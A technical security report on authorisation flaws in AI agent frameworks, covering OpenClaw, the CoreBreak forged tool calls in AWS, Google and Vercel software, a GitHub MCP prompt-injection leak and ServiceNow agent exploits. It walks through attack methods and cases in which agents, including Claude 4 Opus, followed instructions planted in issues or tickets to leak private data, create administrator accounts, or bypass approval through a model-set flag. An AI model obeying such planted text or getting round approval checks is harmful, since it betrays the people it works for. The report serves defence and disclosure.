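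Their narrower recommendations are easier to act on. Owners' lists should use permanent identifiers. Changing the approval policy should require a separate protocol with a higher level of trust. OpenClaw should check a sandbox's settings before creating the sandbox and verify signatures on skills, the packages of instructions that people download to teach an agent new tasks.

A more doubtful proposal is for OpenClaw to tag every piece of text in the model's context with its origin, and to authorise each tool call according to the origin of the instruction behind it. The software can record where each piece of text came from, but it is much harder to determine which piece caused a particular call. If an agent reads Dana's request and a stranger's email and then sends a file, either could have prompted the call. The policy would have to treat the whole run as suspect or rely on a guess.

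### Where a single check would not have helped

The 77 advisories on shell commands show that a well-placed check can still fail. OpenClaw used a single pipeline to decide whether a node could run a command. The pipeline checked every command by analysing its text, but the shell sometimes interpreted that text differently. For example, many Unix programs accept shortened option names, so a caller could use a forbidden option by abbreviating it. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest starting approved programs directly, without a shell, which would remove the second interpretation.

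A malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, avoided the checks in a different way. It claimed to fetch financial data, but its instructions led the agent to tell the user that they had to install a program first. The program was malware, and the user ran it themselves. The agent made no forbidden call, so there was nothing for an authorisation check to refuse. The defence has to come earlier, when the registry accepts a skill or the owner installs it.

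Because plugins run in the gateway's process, a malicious one could presumably bypass any check on the usual routes. OpenClaw tells owners in its documentation to install plugins only from sources they trust. The repairs to the plugin routes protect an owner from outsiders who misuse a legitimate plugin, but they can't protect against a malicious plugin.

The documentation also describes an exception for the gateway's shared token or password. A client that presents either one to certain HTTP addresses gets the full default set of operator scopes, even if it asked for fewer. An owner who gives a script the shared token therefore can't limit its access at those addresses by having it request only `operator.read`.

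### One project under heavy scrutiny

OpenClaw's 470 advisories partly reflect how much attention it received from researchers, so the count alone doesn't establish that it is less secure than other agent software. The project gathered more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch, and many researchers began examining it before it had a mature process for handling their reports. A coordinated audit accounted for the first 73 advisories. A rival with the same flaws and a tenth of the attention would have far fewer advisories, and a company that sells a closed product might publish none.

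The breakdown by surface also reflects where researchers looked. Between the February and April snapshots, the number of advisories about shell commands rose from 46 to 77, but their share fell from 24% to 16%. The share fell because researchers found even more problems elsewhere, not because the rules for shell commands became safer. The counts also depend on how people file reports. People filed one mistake about display names as 13 advisories across different services, but they could as easily have filed it as one.

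An advisory also doesn't mean that anyone was attacked. The total leaves out weaknesses that another project might have counted, because the maintainers decline reports that fall outside their trust model. For example, one agent's session can access another's by default. OpenClaw treats this as intended behaviour within a team, but a company with stricter expectations might not.

OpenClaw's unusually detailed history shows a sequence of repairs that a survey of many projects at one moment would have missed. Its developers centralised the owner-only check in February. Within two weeks they had to extend it to agent runs, and between late April and early June they repaired the MCP loopback five times. This sequence suggests that moving a check into shared code is easier than finding every route that doesn't call that code. The developers have to repeat the search each time someone adds a protocol,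 a hook or a new way to start an agent.

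## CoreBreak: tool calls that no model had made

OpenClaw's developers had to stop relying on labels that a caller could write. In the summer of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and the web hosting company Vercel each fixed a more basic fault, which let their agent software run a tool without confirming that the model had called it.

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the co-founders of Stealth, found the flaws and presented them as CoreBreak that August at Black Hat USA, a security conference. They also answered questions by email for The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools Without Running* (2026). Unlike prompt injection, CoreBreak doesn't require the attacker to manipulate the model. On several of the routes the model never runs, so the developer's standing instructions and any filters on the model's input and output have no effect.

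### How a message becomes a tool call

A model keeps no memory between requests, so on each pass through its loop the runtime sends the whole conversation again as a list of messages. The list includes earlier tool calls and their results as ordinary data. The runtime can safely run a tool call that it has just received from the model. But sometimes it has to pick up a call that was already in the list, for example after the conversation paused for a person to approve it. It must then establish where the call came from (its provenance). The flawed software inferred this from the form of the data, or from something else that an attacker could supply.

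How much a caller gains from a forged request depends on what they could already do without it. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds. The shop doesn't let customers refund themselves, and relies on the model to read the order and apply the refund policy. A customer who can insert a refund request gets the money without the model checking the order. If the agent's only tool cancels the customer's own order, which the customer can also do on the website, they gain almost nothing by forging a request.

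CoreBreak is therefore most dangerous where an agent has more authority than its caller and only the model's judgement limits how the caller can use that authority. Checking that a tool call came from the model restores this limit but doesn't make the model's judgement reliable. If the model follows a stranger's instructions in an email, the resulting call passes the check because the model did make it. The runtime still needs to decide whether the caller may use that tool with those arguments.

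### Amazon's AgentCore harness

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its harness is a ready-made version of the loop above that AWS runs for the customer. An application starts a turn by sending messages to an interface called InvokeHarness.

The attacker had to be an authenticated caller of that interface. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message in the request contained a tool-use block, the loop could run the named tool directly. The caller wrote that block and so chose the tool and its arguments. The attacker could run only the tools that the customer had configured on that harness.

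By 31 July 2026, AWS had added a check that rejects a caller's tool-use block in the final message before it reaches the loop. Customers didn't have to do anything. AWS scored the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0, while CERT.hr (2026) lists 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. Both scores are based on the attacker needing an account with few privileges.

The check covers only the final message because tool-use blocks can legitimately appear earlier in the list. Some customers run a tool in their own application and then send back the model's request followed by the result. trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a detailed analysis written largely with AI, explains this arrangement and points out that the repair closes one route but does not establish provenance in general. A caller can presumably still send a false result and mislead the model about what a tool did.

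The repair also leaves customers to decide what each caller may do. In documentation quoted by trackr.live, AWS states that anyone who passes authentication can reach the tools configured on the harness, and that customers are responsible for authorising callers. AWS sells a gateway that can enforce rules about who may call which tool with which arguments. With such rules, a forged request could have done only what its sender was allowed to do, though the gateway doesn't detect whether a model made the request.

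### Google's Agent Development Kit

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a library for building agents. A developer can mark a tool as requiring confirmation, and ADK then holds each call to that tool until a person approves it. ADK sends a confirmation request with an identifier, and the approver's application returns a response with the same identifier.

To exploit CVE-2026-18236, an attacker had to be able to add or alter events in the agent's session history. ADK for Python then accepted a forged approval, because it didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the arguments matched the original call, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026). The attacker could approve a call that the model had never made, or get approval for one call and run it with different arguments. Lutra Security's *Google-ADK Continuation Forgery* (2026)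 lists all versions before 2.5.0 as affected. Google added the missing checks in 2.5.0, which it released on 16 July.

Google gave the flaw a single score of 9.3, assuming that the attacker needs no account. That score is fair for an application that lets anyone on the internet post events to a session, but too high for one in which only the developer's own code can write to the history.

The same release fixed a second flaw, in a mode that lets an agent resume after an interruption. In this mode, ADK accepted tool requests inside messages attributed to the user and could run any registered tool without consulting the model. ADK now rejects such messages. This flaw has no CVE number of its own. The researchers told The Hacker News that Google gave one to the forged approvals because they affected the default configuration, whereas the resumable mode is newer and off by default. Upgrading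 fixes both flaws, but a developer who copied only the repair described in the CVE record would still have the second.

Google's new comparison relies on the session history being accurate. An attacker who could write events that appeared to come from the agent could presumably forge both the original call and a matching approval. Applications therefore still have to control who can write to the history.

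### Vercel's harness packages

Vercel publishes the AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, and two packages that connect it to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The coding agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because it installs and runs a lot of code that nobody has read. Tools that look up secrets or deploy software run outside it, on the host. A relay carries the agent's requests from the sandbox to those tools.

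Other programs in the sandbox could also send requests to the relay, so it had to identify the ones that came from the agent. On Linux, it accepted a request if the command line of the program making it contained the path of an approved helper script. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes this check for Codex, and Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) describes it for OpenCode, where the flaw is CVE-2026-64651. Whoever starts a program chooses its command line, so any program in the sandbox could include the approved path.

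An attack needed Linux, an active session with at least one host tool, and hostile code already running in the sandbox. Both flaws score 6.3, the lowest in the CoreBreak group, largely because of that last condition. The condition is plausible, since a malicious dependency or build script would meet it, and the sandbox exists to contain such code.

Vercel published the fixes on 10 July. The relay no longer relies on the command line. When the model requests a tool, the software records the tool's name and input as a short-lived, single-use authorisation, and the relay accepts only a request that matches it exactly. If the model asks to deploy the branch `fix-12`, a hostile program can't use the authorisation to deploy another branch or read a password. Neither record describes a check on which program uses the authorisation, so a program that sent the identical request first might still receive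 the result, which would matter if the result was a secret.

The first fixed versions are 1.0.29 for Codex and 1.0.28 for OpenCode. The CVE records are unreliable on this point, because the Codex record's description names the OpenCode package and the OpenCode record's structured data gives 1.0.29. The Hacker News confirmed the fixed versions by checking GitHub's advisories for each package.

### Using one approval for a different call

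ADK's forged approvals are easier to understand with a small example. Suppose the intern may ask an agent to restart servers, but Dana has to approve each restart. The server stores nothing between turns, so the intern's browser holds the conversation and sends it back each time. The intern asks for a restart of `test-2`, and the model produces this call:

```
call 17: restart_server(host = "test-2")
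```

Dana approves call 17, which would restart `test-2`. Before the conversation goes back to the server, the intern changes `test-2` to `production-1`. The server finds a call numbered 17 and an approval for call 17, so it restarts the production machine, which Dana didn't approve.

The server can prevent this by binding the approval to the call. When Dana approves, it computes a tag:

tag = HMAC(secret, [session, call ID, tool, arguments])

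HMAC is a standard function that turns a secret and some data into a short code, called a tag. Without the secret, nobody can produce the right tag for different data. The tag accompanies the approval. Just before running a call, the server recomputes the tag from that call and refuses to run it if the two tags don't match.

| What the intern tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Changes the host to `production-1` | The arguments differ, so the tag doesn't match |
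| Changes the tool to `delete_server` | The tool differs, so the tag doesn't match |
| Copies the call and its approval into another session | The session differs, so the tag doesn't match |
| Sends the approved call a second time | The tag matches, and `test-2` restarts again |

To stop the last of these, the server has to keep a record of used approvals between turns, which the developers may have been trying to avoid. An expiry time inside the tag is a partial substitute, because the intern can then repeat the call only for a short period.

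Vercel's AI SDK offers a signature of this kind. Until June 2026, a client could send a message claiming that a call already had approval, and the server would run the call with whatever arguments the client had chosen, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*. Vercel credited Anthropic's security team and its AI assistant, Claude, with this finding, which was separate from CoreBreak. The server now rechecks the arguments against the tool's schema, rechecks whether the tool needs approval, and verifies the signature if the developer has set a secret.

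If the developer hasn't set a signing secret, a client can still skip human review by forging a well-formed approval. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* documents this and recommends a secret for sensitive tools. Vercel understandably left signing optional so that existing applications would keep working, but the default still isn't fail-safe.

The first version of the signature was also flawed because it joined the fields with line breaks before signing them, although a field could itself contain a line break. If `/` stands for a line break, the fields `a` and `b/c` become `a/b/c`, and so do `a/b` and `c`. A signature for one pair was therefore valid for the other. In July Vercel switched to JSON, which marks where each field ends, as NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36* explains. The server still accepts old signatures whose fields contain no line breaks, so approvals pending during the upgrade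 aren't lost.

AI SDK lists the tool name, call ID and arguments as the signed fields. The session isn't among them, so an application that needs approvals to stay within one conversation should probably check that itself. The server signs the call when it asks for approval, before anyone has answered, so the signature proves that the server asked about this exact call but not that Dana approved it. The signature is enough when the person at the browser is entitled to approve the call. In the example, the intern could approve the restart without Dana, much as OpenClaw's `/approve` command allowed.

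In the AI SDK, if the developer's policy on the server denies a call, the tool doesn't run, even if the approval has a correct signature. The policy should take precedence, because an approval should let a permitted call proceed and should never grant permission. The approval mechanism can't cover subagents' tools or tools that the model's provider runs on its own machines.

Binding doesn't help if the model can turn off the approval step. On 3 August, AWS disclosed such a flaw in a package of ready-made tools for Strands, its open-source agent library. The package's shell tool asked a person to approve each command but also had a `non_interactive` parameter that the model could set. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), a prompt injection could use this parameter to bypass the approval. A setting like that belongs in the developer's configuration, where the model can't change it.

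### Who has to check the history in Strands

Ingber and Ivgi say that AWS built the AgentCore harness on Strands. AWS's fix protects the managed harness but not applications that developers build on Strands themselves. When The Hacker News checked on 5 August, the Python version of Strands still contained a branch under the comment "Skip model invocation if the latest message contains ToolUse." A contributor had warned in April that outsiders might use that branch to reach tools and had proposed removing it. The project closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it.

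AWS told the researchers that this behaviour falls on the customer's side of its shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers. It changed the documentation instead of the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now states that an agent treats its message history as trusted input, and warns that if the latest message contains a tool-call block, the Python library runs that tool without calling a model. Developers should build the history from their own application, not from anything a caller can influence.

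AWS has a reasonable case. A library has no way of checking whether the messages a program passes to it came from a protected database or from a stranger's web request. Only the application's developer knows that. The branch also has a legitimate use, as trackr.live argues, because it lets an agent resume a call that was waiting when the program stopped. A Strands application that accepts only plain text from its users and controls the message history itself isn't exposed.

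A developer can easily let callers forge tool calls without ever deciding to trust them. A typical program reads a `prompt` field from a web request and passes it to the agent. The developer expects text, but if the program doesn't check for it, a caller can send structured messages instead, including a tool-call block. One line of code that rejects anything except text would prevent this, but the developer has to know about the danger.

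AWS's own harness is the best evidence that documentation won't be enough. AWS makes Strands, yet if the researchers are right about how it built the harness, its own engineers exposed the shortcut to untrusted callers. Outside developers, who know the library less well, will probably make the same mistake.

Ordinary security tools won't find it for them. In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, Chris Wysopal points out that a dependency scanner looks for versions with published advisories, and the Strands behaviour has no advisory and no fixed version. The scanner can report that an application uses Strands, but not that the application passes a stranger's messages to it. Wysopal co-founded Veracode, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, so he has little reason to exaggerate this limitation.

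A developer who filters the history may have to delete more than one message. Strands looks only at the last message, but if that message is deleted because it contains a tool-call block, the one before it becomes the last and may contain another. Strands Agents therefore recommends repeating the step until the final message has no tool-call blocks. Even then, a forged tool result elsewhere in the history can mislead the model. Rejecting the whole request is simpler where the application allows it.

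AI SDK, by contrast, assumes that the client controls the message history, because the client usually sends it back on every turn. It therefore rechecks approvals before running a tool. This gives some protection even when a developer has never considered who controls the history, although applications built on AI SDK can still be unsafe because the signature is optional.

On balance, AWS is right that the developer must decide which history to trust, but wrong to let the library trust it automatically. Strands could refuse to start from a tool-call block unless the developer explicitly asked to resume one. It already has a narrower branch, just above the disputed one, that restores a request the agent saved before an interruption. Some applications probably depend on the broader shortcut and would need to change a line or two, but that seems worthwhile to make everyone else safe by default.

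### What a log can prove

The advisories don't address whether anyone exploited these flaws before they were fixed. Ingber and Ivgi sent working demonstrations to the companies and haven't published them. A company that wants to know whether it was attacked has to check its own records and be able to match each tool run to the event that authorised it.

Before version 2.5.0, an approval in ADK's history showed that ADK had received a yes, but not that the tool and arguments that ran were the ones the approver had seen. The old approvals weren't necessarily forged, but a company using them to satisfy an auditor needs other evidence of what people approved.

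CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records who called an AgentCore agent but may leave out the content of the messages, so a forged request could look the same as an ordinary one. The harness also produces traces, timed records of each step in a request, including model calls and tool runs. According to trackr.live, customers can't see these traces until they turn on a setting in their AWS account, and nothing warns them if they haven't.

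With traces available, an investigator can look for tools that ran before any model had asked for them. The order of events is essential:

```
ordinary request:  model call -> tool run -> model call
forged request:    tool run -> model call
```

Both traces contain a tool run and a model call, because the agent normally sends a tool's result to the model. Checking only whether a trace includes a model call would therefore miss the forged request. Checking whether the first tool run came before the first model call detects it here, but misses a forged call that comes later in the same trace, after a genuine one.

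It is better to give each model response an identifier and record that identifier with every tool run the response requested, along with the arguments and the identity the tool ran under. Before running a tool, the runtime should verify that the identified response requested the call. If the runtime only copies the identifier from the incoming message into the log, an attacker who forges a tool call can forge the identifier too.

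Searches of this kind can also mislead. If the system records only a sample of events, an unrecorded model call looks like an attack. If an update changes the name the system logs tool runs under, the search finds nothing and the agent appears safe. An engineer should first run the search on a trace known to contain a tool run. To test AWS's fix, trackr.live suggests sending the harness a request for a tool that doesn't exist, then keeping the refusal and the trace showing that no tool ran.

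## GitHub and ServiceNow: permitted calls made for the wrong person

The CoreBreak repairs help a runtime confirm that a model made a call, but a stranger may have prompted the model to make it. In May 2025 two researchers got an agent to publish its owner's private data through GitHub's MCP server, using only calls that the owner's token allowed. Later that year another researcher did much the same to agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support tickets and other internal work. He also found a way to pose as any user of the platform.

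### A stranger's issue and the owner's token

GitHub keeps software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can open an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent use the user's token to read issues and files and propose changes.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner attacked a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The researchers opened an issue on the game that contained instructions for any agent that read it. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, through Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions, read the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private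 projects, the owner's salary, and a plan to move to South America.

| Call | Why the token allowed it | What a check on the call lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues on the game | Anyone may read them | A stranger wrote one of them |
| Read the private repositories | They belong to the user | The stranger's text prompted the call |
| Open a pull request on the game | The user may write there | The contents came from a private repository |

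The owner was entitled to make each of these calls. Invariant Labs therefore says that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, and an attentive user might have wondered why a question about the game's issues required reading a private repository. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The attack also worked on Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time and had extensive safety training. Newer models may well ignore that particular GitHub issue, and one successful demonstration doesn't establish any model's failure rate. Even so, a repository owner would want better protection for private data, such as a salary, than the model's judgement.

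### Instructions from someone who never called

PolicyLayer's *GitHub MCP Prompt Injection* calls this "the classic confused deputy", which is mostly right because the agent, like Tymshare's compiler, could access files that the person directing it could not.

The GitHub agent is harder to repair than the compiler because the stranger never called the agent. The compiler's user ran the compiler and gave it a file name, so the operating system could at least have checked whether the user had permission to use that file. On GitHub, authentication correctly identified the only caller, the owner. The stranger's part in the request existed only as text in the model's context, next to the owner's question.

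Hardy's solution was to have each party supply its own authority along with its request. On GitHub, any call that the issue prompted would run with the permissions of the issue's author, so the attempt to read a private repository would fail. However, it is difficult to decide which text prompted a call. A cruder version avoids that question by limiting the agent to a stranger's permissions as soon as it reads anything the stranger wrote. This would be safe, but an agent that had read an outsider's bug report could no longer fix the bug.

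### Narrower tokens, shorter sessions and filtered issues

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind the attack a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of leak, though people want each of them from an agent.

If the owner had issued a narrower token that covered only the game's repository, the agent could not have read the private data. For someone who only wants help with one public project, this takes little effort and is probably the best answer. Invariant Labs objects that token permissions are rigid and limit what an agent can do. A developer who works across ten repositories would have to keep several tokens and choose the right one for each task, and people in a hurry tend to issue one that covers everything.

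Invariant Labs proposes a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. Software in front of the server compares each call with the earlier ones and refuses it if the repository or its owner has changed. The check now has to evaluate something like

allow(caller, tool, arguments, earlier calls)

because nothing in the private read looks wrong on its own. The agent keeps its broad token, and the owner can start a new session to work on another project. But the owner can't ask it to copy a fix from one repository to another. The rule also covers only the repository tools on its list, so an agent with an email tool from a different server could still send private files out that way. Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces the rule, though the rule itself is simple enough for others to implement. Policies that track where data came from can draw finer distinctions.

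In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the inputs of tool calls to public repositories for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and blocking any calls that contained them unless the user chose to proceed (GitHub, 2025). The scan would presumably not have blocked the Pacman pull request, because a salary isn't that kind of secret.

In December, GitHub (2025) announced that users could choose exactly which tools the server offers, mainly to save space in the model's context. Leaving out the tools that write to repositories also prevents the agent from sending data out through GitHub, but it then can't open pull requests either. The following month, GitHub (2026) began filtering tools by the token's scopes. This would not have stopped the demonstrated attack, because the token already had the permissions the attack needed.

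The December release also added two defences against hostile text. By default, the server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden passages from issues and pull requests, but it does not remove visible instructions. An optional lockdown mode for public repositories withholds issues, pull requests and comments written by anyone without push access, meaning permission to change the project's code directly.

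Lockdown mode should have stopped the Pacman attack, because the stranger had no push access. But an agent that helps with a public project is often meant to read what strangers write. GitHub lists issue triage, spam detection and planning among the jobs that may need lockdown switched off. An owner who wanted help with outsiders' bug reports would therefore have to turn off the defence designed for that situation, or combine a narrow token with careful limits on what the agent can write.

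The lockdown check later turned out to have its own confused-deputy flaw. According to GitHub's advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a server shared over HTTP kept the connection of the first user to log in and used it for every later user's lockdown checks. If Dana connected before the intern, the server would look up the intern's repositories with Dana's token and could wrongly classify an outsider's text as safe to show the model. If Dana's token expired, the check would return an error for everyone until somebody restarted the server. OSV's *GitHub MCP Server* (2026) lists versions from 0.22.0 as affected and 1.1.2 as the fixed version.

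### One agent recruits another

On ServiceNow, the attacker's text reached an agent that couldn't do the damage itself but found another agent that could. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that secures online business software, described the attack in November 2025.

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can pass tasks to one another. A component called the Orchestrator searches for a suitable agent when the current one can't finish a job. It considers agents on the same team that have the "discoverable" setting switched on. By default, ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same chat assistant on one team and made them discoverable, often without the administrator realising it.

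Costello used two agents that came with the product. One read support tickets to categorise them. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records. He deployed them in a channel that only an administrator could use. He then made an account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and used it to create a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator asked for help with that ticket, the categorising agent called the Record Management agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the new one, where the limited account could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out and to give a malicious user the administrator role.

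By default, both agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation, so the escalation between them did not depend on the second agent having a more powerful account. The categorising agent already had the necessary permission but lacked the tool, so it used the second agent's. A check on whether the administrator could update tickets would have passed, just as a check on the GitHub owner's token did.

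ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow is right that the feature is meant to let agents pass tasks to each other. Putting agents on one team without making this obvious is harder to defend, because an administrator who deploys a harmless ticket reader has little reason to check what else it can reach.

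AppOmni advises splitting agents into teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. The categorising agent would then have found no other agent to recruit. However, agents on different teams can't help with an unexpected request, and somebody has to design and update the teams. An attacker can also still do whatever the remaining team can do. Administrators can instead turn off an agent's discoverable setting, but ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* explains that the same setting lets the software match an agent to what a user types, so users would apparently lose that matching too.

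AppOmni's other main recommendation is supervised mode, in which a person approves each use of a powerful tool. The administrator may then notice that a request to categorise a ticket has turned into an edit, but every legitimate edit takes longer. A separate property can make supervised tools run without approval, but ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* confirms that it is off by default. AppOmni also recommends monitoring, and launched a product for that on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025).

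### Whose rights the agents use

A common recommendation for confused deputies is to run the agent with the rights of the person who asked. ServiceNow already did this by default, and the attack worked because that person was an administrator. Under this rule, an intern's own requests run with only an intern's rights, but the intern can still leave instructions where an administrator's agent will read them.

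The alternative on ServiceNow is to give an agent a fixed account of its own, called an AI user. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* recommends this only where the agent needs more rights than its users have, because under the default setting such a job would simply fail. It does bring back the older form of the problem. Suppose the intern may start agent A, which runs under an AI user with an administrator's roles, and A passes a task to agent B, which only administrators may start:

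1. ServiceNow checks whether the intern may start A. The answer is yes.
2. A runs as its AI user.
3. ServiceNow checks whether A's AI user may start B. The answer is yes again.

Step 3 checks only the identity of the component immediately before B, not the intern's. This may be what the company wants, for example if A only ever calls B to reset the intern's own password. But the safety of the arrangement then depends on which requests A, a language model, passes on. The access lists don't help with this, since they control who may start an agent and not what it does afterwards.

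ServiceNow also offers role masking, which limits an agent to roles that the requester has and an administrator has approved. If Dana has the roles `admin` and `ticket_editor`, and the administrator has approved `ticket_editor` and `report_reader`, the agent gets only `ticket_editor`. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, masks apply at each step from workflow to agent to tool, but administrators can't apply one to an agent that runs as an AI user.

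A mask that left out the administrator role should have stopped Costello's agents from making somebody an administrator. It probably wouldn't have stopped them from copying the confidential ticket, because an agent that edits tickets for Dana needs a role that covers tickets in general, including the confidential one and the attacker's.

### An administrator by email address

In Costello's other ServiceNow finding, which he named BodySnatcher, the attacker gave the agent instructions directly rather than through injected text. ServiceNow's software identified the attacker as an administrator.

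The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, was in the connection between ServiceNow and outside chat services. ServiceNow's Virtual Agent interface lets employees ask for a laptop or report a fault from Slack or Microsoft Teams. AppOmni explains that each integration has to identify both the outside service and the user. A secret identifies the service, and a process called auto-linking matches the user to a ServiceNow account.

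ServiceNow shipped its new integrations for AI agents with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it from one installation could use it at another. Auto-linking then required only an email address. An outsider who had the secret and knew an administrator's address could act as that administrator for the rest of the conversation, without a password, single sign-on or a second login factor.

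On its own, this flaw was fairly limited, as Costello acknowledges. The attacker could send messages in someone else's name, perhaps asking support staff to create an account, but the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. Agents made the flaw far more serious because they could act on a message without anybody reading the reply.

The route to the agents resembled those in nginx-ui and OpenClaw. Outside agents could start ServiceNow's own agents through an interface that required a login. After login, this interface only converted each request into the Virtual Agent interface's format and put it in the same queue. An attacker could therefore avoid the login by sending a request in that format directly to the Virtual Agent interface. According to ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent*, administrators choose which assistants may invoke an agent. But Costello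 found that any active agent would run on this route, whether or not anyone had deployed it, provided the apparent user had permission.

He demonstrated the attack with the Record Management agent from his earlier work. The agent created an account and gave it administrator rights, and he reset the password and logged in. The agent's record-creating tool was in supervised mode, so the agent asked its user to confirm each step first. He never saw these questions, but he could still send confirmations, and ServiceNow accepted them as the administrator's. An approval sent through the same channel as the request gives no further evidence of who sent it.

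AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* dates the public record to 12 January 2026 and lists ServiceNow's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. Customers who run their own copies need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) gives 5.0.26 as the first affected version of the agents application and AppOmni gives 5.0.24, but both list the same fixed versions.

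AppOmni's statement that cloud customers don't need to do anything is slightly too reassuring. ServiceNow said in its advisory, as quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, that it had updated "the majority of hosted instances", and the public record mentions separate updates for hosted customers with unusual configurations.

ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the Record Management agent. AppOmni considers these repairs too narrow, because customers may have built integrations with the same weakness. It recommends requiring a second login factor when an integration links an outside person to an account. This would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation, but it adds a step for employees who ask questions through Slack. The script that links accounts must also carry out the check, so changing the setting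 alone isn't enough.

It also recommends reviewing new agents before deployment and switching off agents that nobody uses. ServiceNow can list agents idle for more than 90 days. Some of these will be needed again, for instance at the end of the financial year, but switching an agent back on is a minor nuisance.

Some of ServiceNow's defaults are now tighter. ServiceNow states that new instances deny access to agents until an administrator configures it, and its *Skill discovery AI agent* describes one built-in agent with third-party access off by default. These settings leave fewer agents for an impostor to find, but an impostor who is accepted as an administrator will also get past most access lists.

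### A true identity and a false one

In the GitHub attack and the recruited-agent attack, the software identified its user correctly. A second login factor would not have stopped either attack, because the owner and the administrator really had logged in. The mistake was to assume that everything the agent did was for them.

In BodySnatcher, by contrast, the agent did what its apparent user asked. A defence like IntentFlow, which compares each argument with the user's request, would have found that creating an administrator matched the request. Every later check also worked correctly, but was applied to the administrator being impersonated instead of the attacker. That administrator was allowed to start the agent, the agent could use the administrator's roles, and the administrator appeared to have confirmed each step.

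The difference also affects how each attack would be investigated. After the GitHub attack, the log would correctly show the owner's account making every call, and an investigator would need the text the model had read to find out why. After BodySnatcher, the log would attribute the calls to an administrator who had done nothing, so the investigator would need records of how an outsider came to use that account.

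### Refusing the agent whoever asks

Denying an agent an operation altogether helps with both kinds of failure, because the decision doesn't depend on who is asking or why. ServiceNow did this when it removed the Record Management agent. OpenClaw's developers tried to do it for settings by maintaining, by hand, a list of those that the owner-only `gateway` tool could not change.

The advisory on that list's failure, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, covers the settings the list had come to miss. Before version 2026.4.23, according to OSV, a prompt injection could make the model change settings for running commands, network connections, forwarding credentials and the operator's own policy. The changes could survive a restart, so the attacker's influence might outlast the conversation that contained the injected text. Only the owner's agent could reach the tool, but the maintainers still rated the flaw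 as high severity because they trust the owner and not the model. This is sensible, since it gives the model fewer permissions than the person it works for.

In version 2026.4.23, the developers replaced the list with an allowlist of settings the tool could change. The allowlist covered only a few settings for prompts, models and how the agent responds to mentions in a chat, and the tool rejected any other change before the request reached the gateway.

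The owner then has to make other changes without the agent's help, which is a minor inconvenience for settings that rarely change. Removing a general-purpose tool is more disruptive. ServiceNow's customers lost an agent that could edit almost any record, and AppOmni expects some of them to build their own replacements, possibly with even more power.

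## How often deployed servers fail to check the caller

The flaws in nginx-ui, OpenClaw and ServiceNow were found because somebody chose to examine those products, so they don't show how common such flaws are. Several teams have tried to measure this for MCP servers. Their results range from about 7% to 100%, mostly because some teams examined source code, some project descriptions, and others machines that answer over the internet. Huang and colleagues analysed the code of 6,137 servers, and their study comes closest to measuring whether a server checks each call.

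### One caller's permission, another caller's request

Huang and colleagues measured a fault they call caller identity confusion, in which a server obtains permission for one caller and then uses it for another, as in their example of the Google server with access to Facebook. They also name a real server that logs in to Slack once, when it starts, and then reads or posts messages for anyone who can reach it. An attack works only if a legitimate user has already authorised the server and the attacker can send it tool calls.

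The analyser, MCPAuthChecker, uses CodeQL, which searches a program's structure with queries. It first finds where a tool call starts executing code, by recognising seven ways developers register tools and recording each tool's handler.

Next, it follows every path from each handler through the functions the handler can reach. It looks for sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and for authorisation checks on the way to them. For each check it records the type of credential, whether the server checks once at start-up or on every call, and whether the result belongs to a particular caller. A path that relies only on an earlier result counts as lacking a proper check.

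Reading the code can't settle every case, because it doesn't reveal whose login set a stored flag. For the tools left unresolved, the analyser starts the server, sends a call and checks whether it succeeds. But a call could also succeed because the server correctly recognised the caller. A direct test would authorise the server as one caller and then call it as another, which Huang and colleagues don't describe doing.

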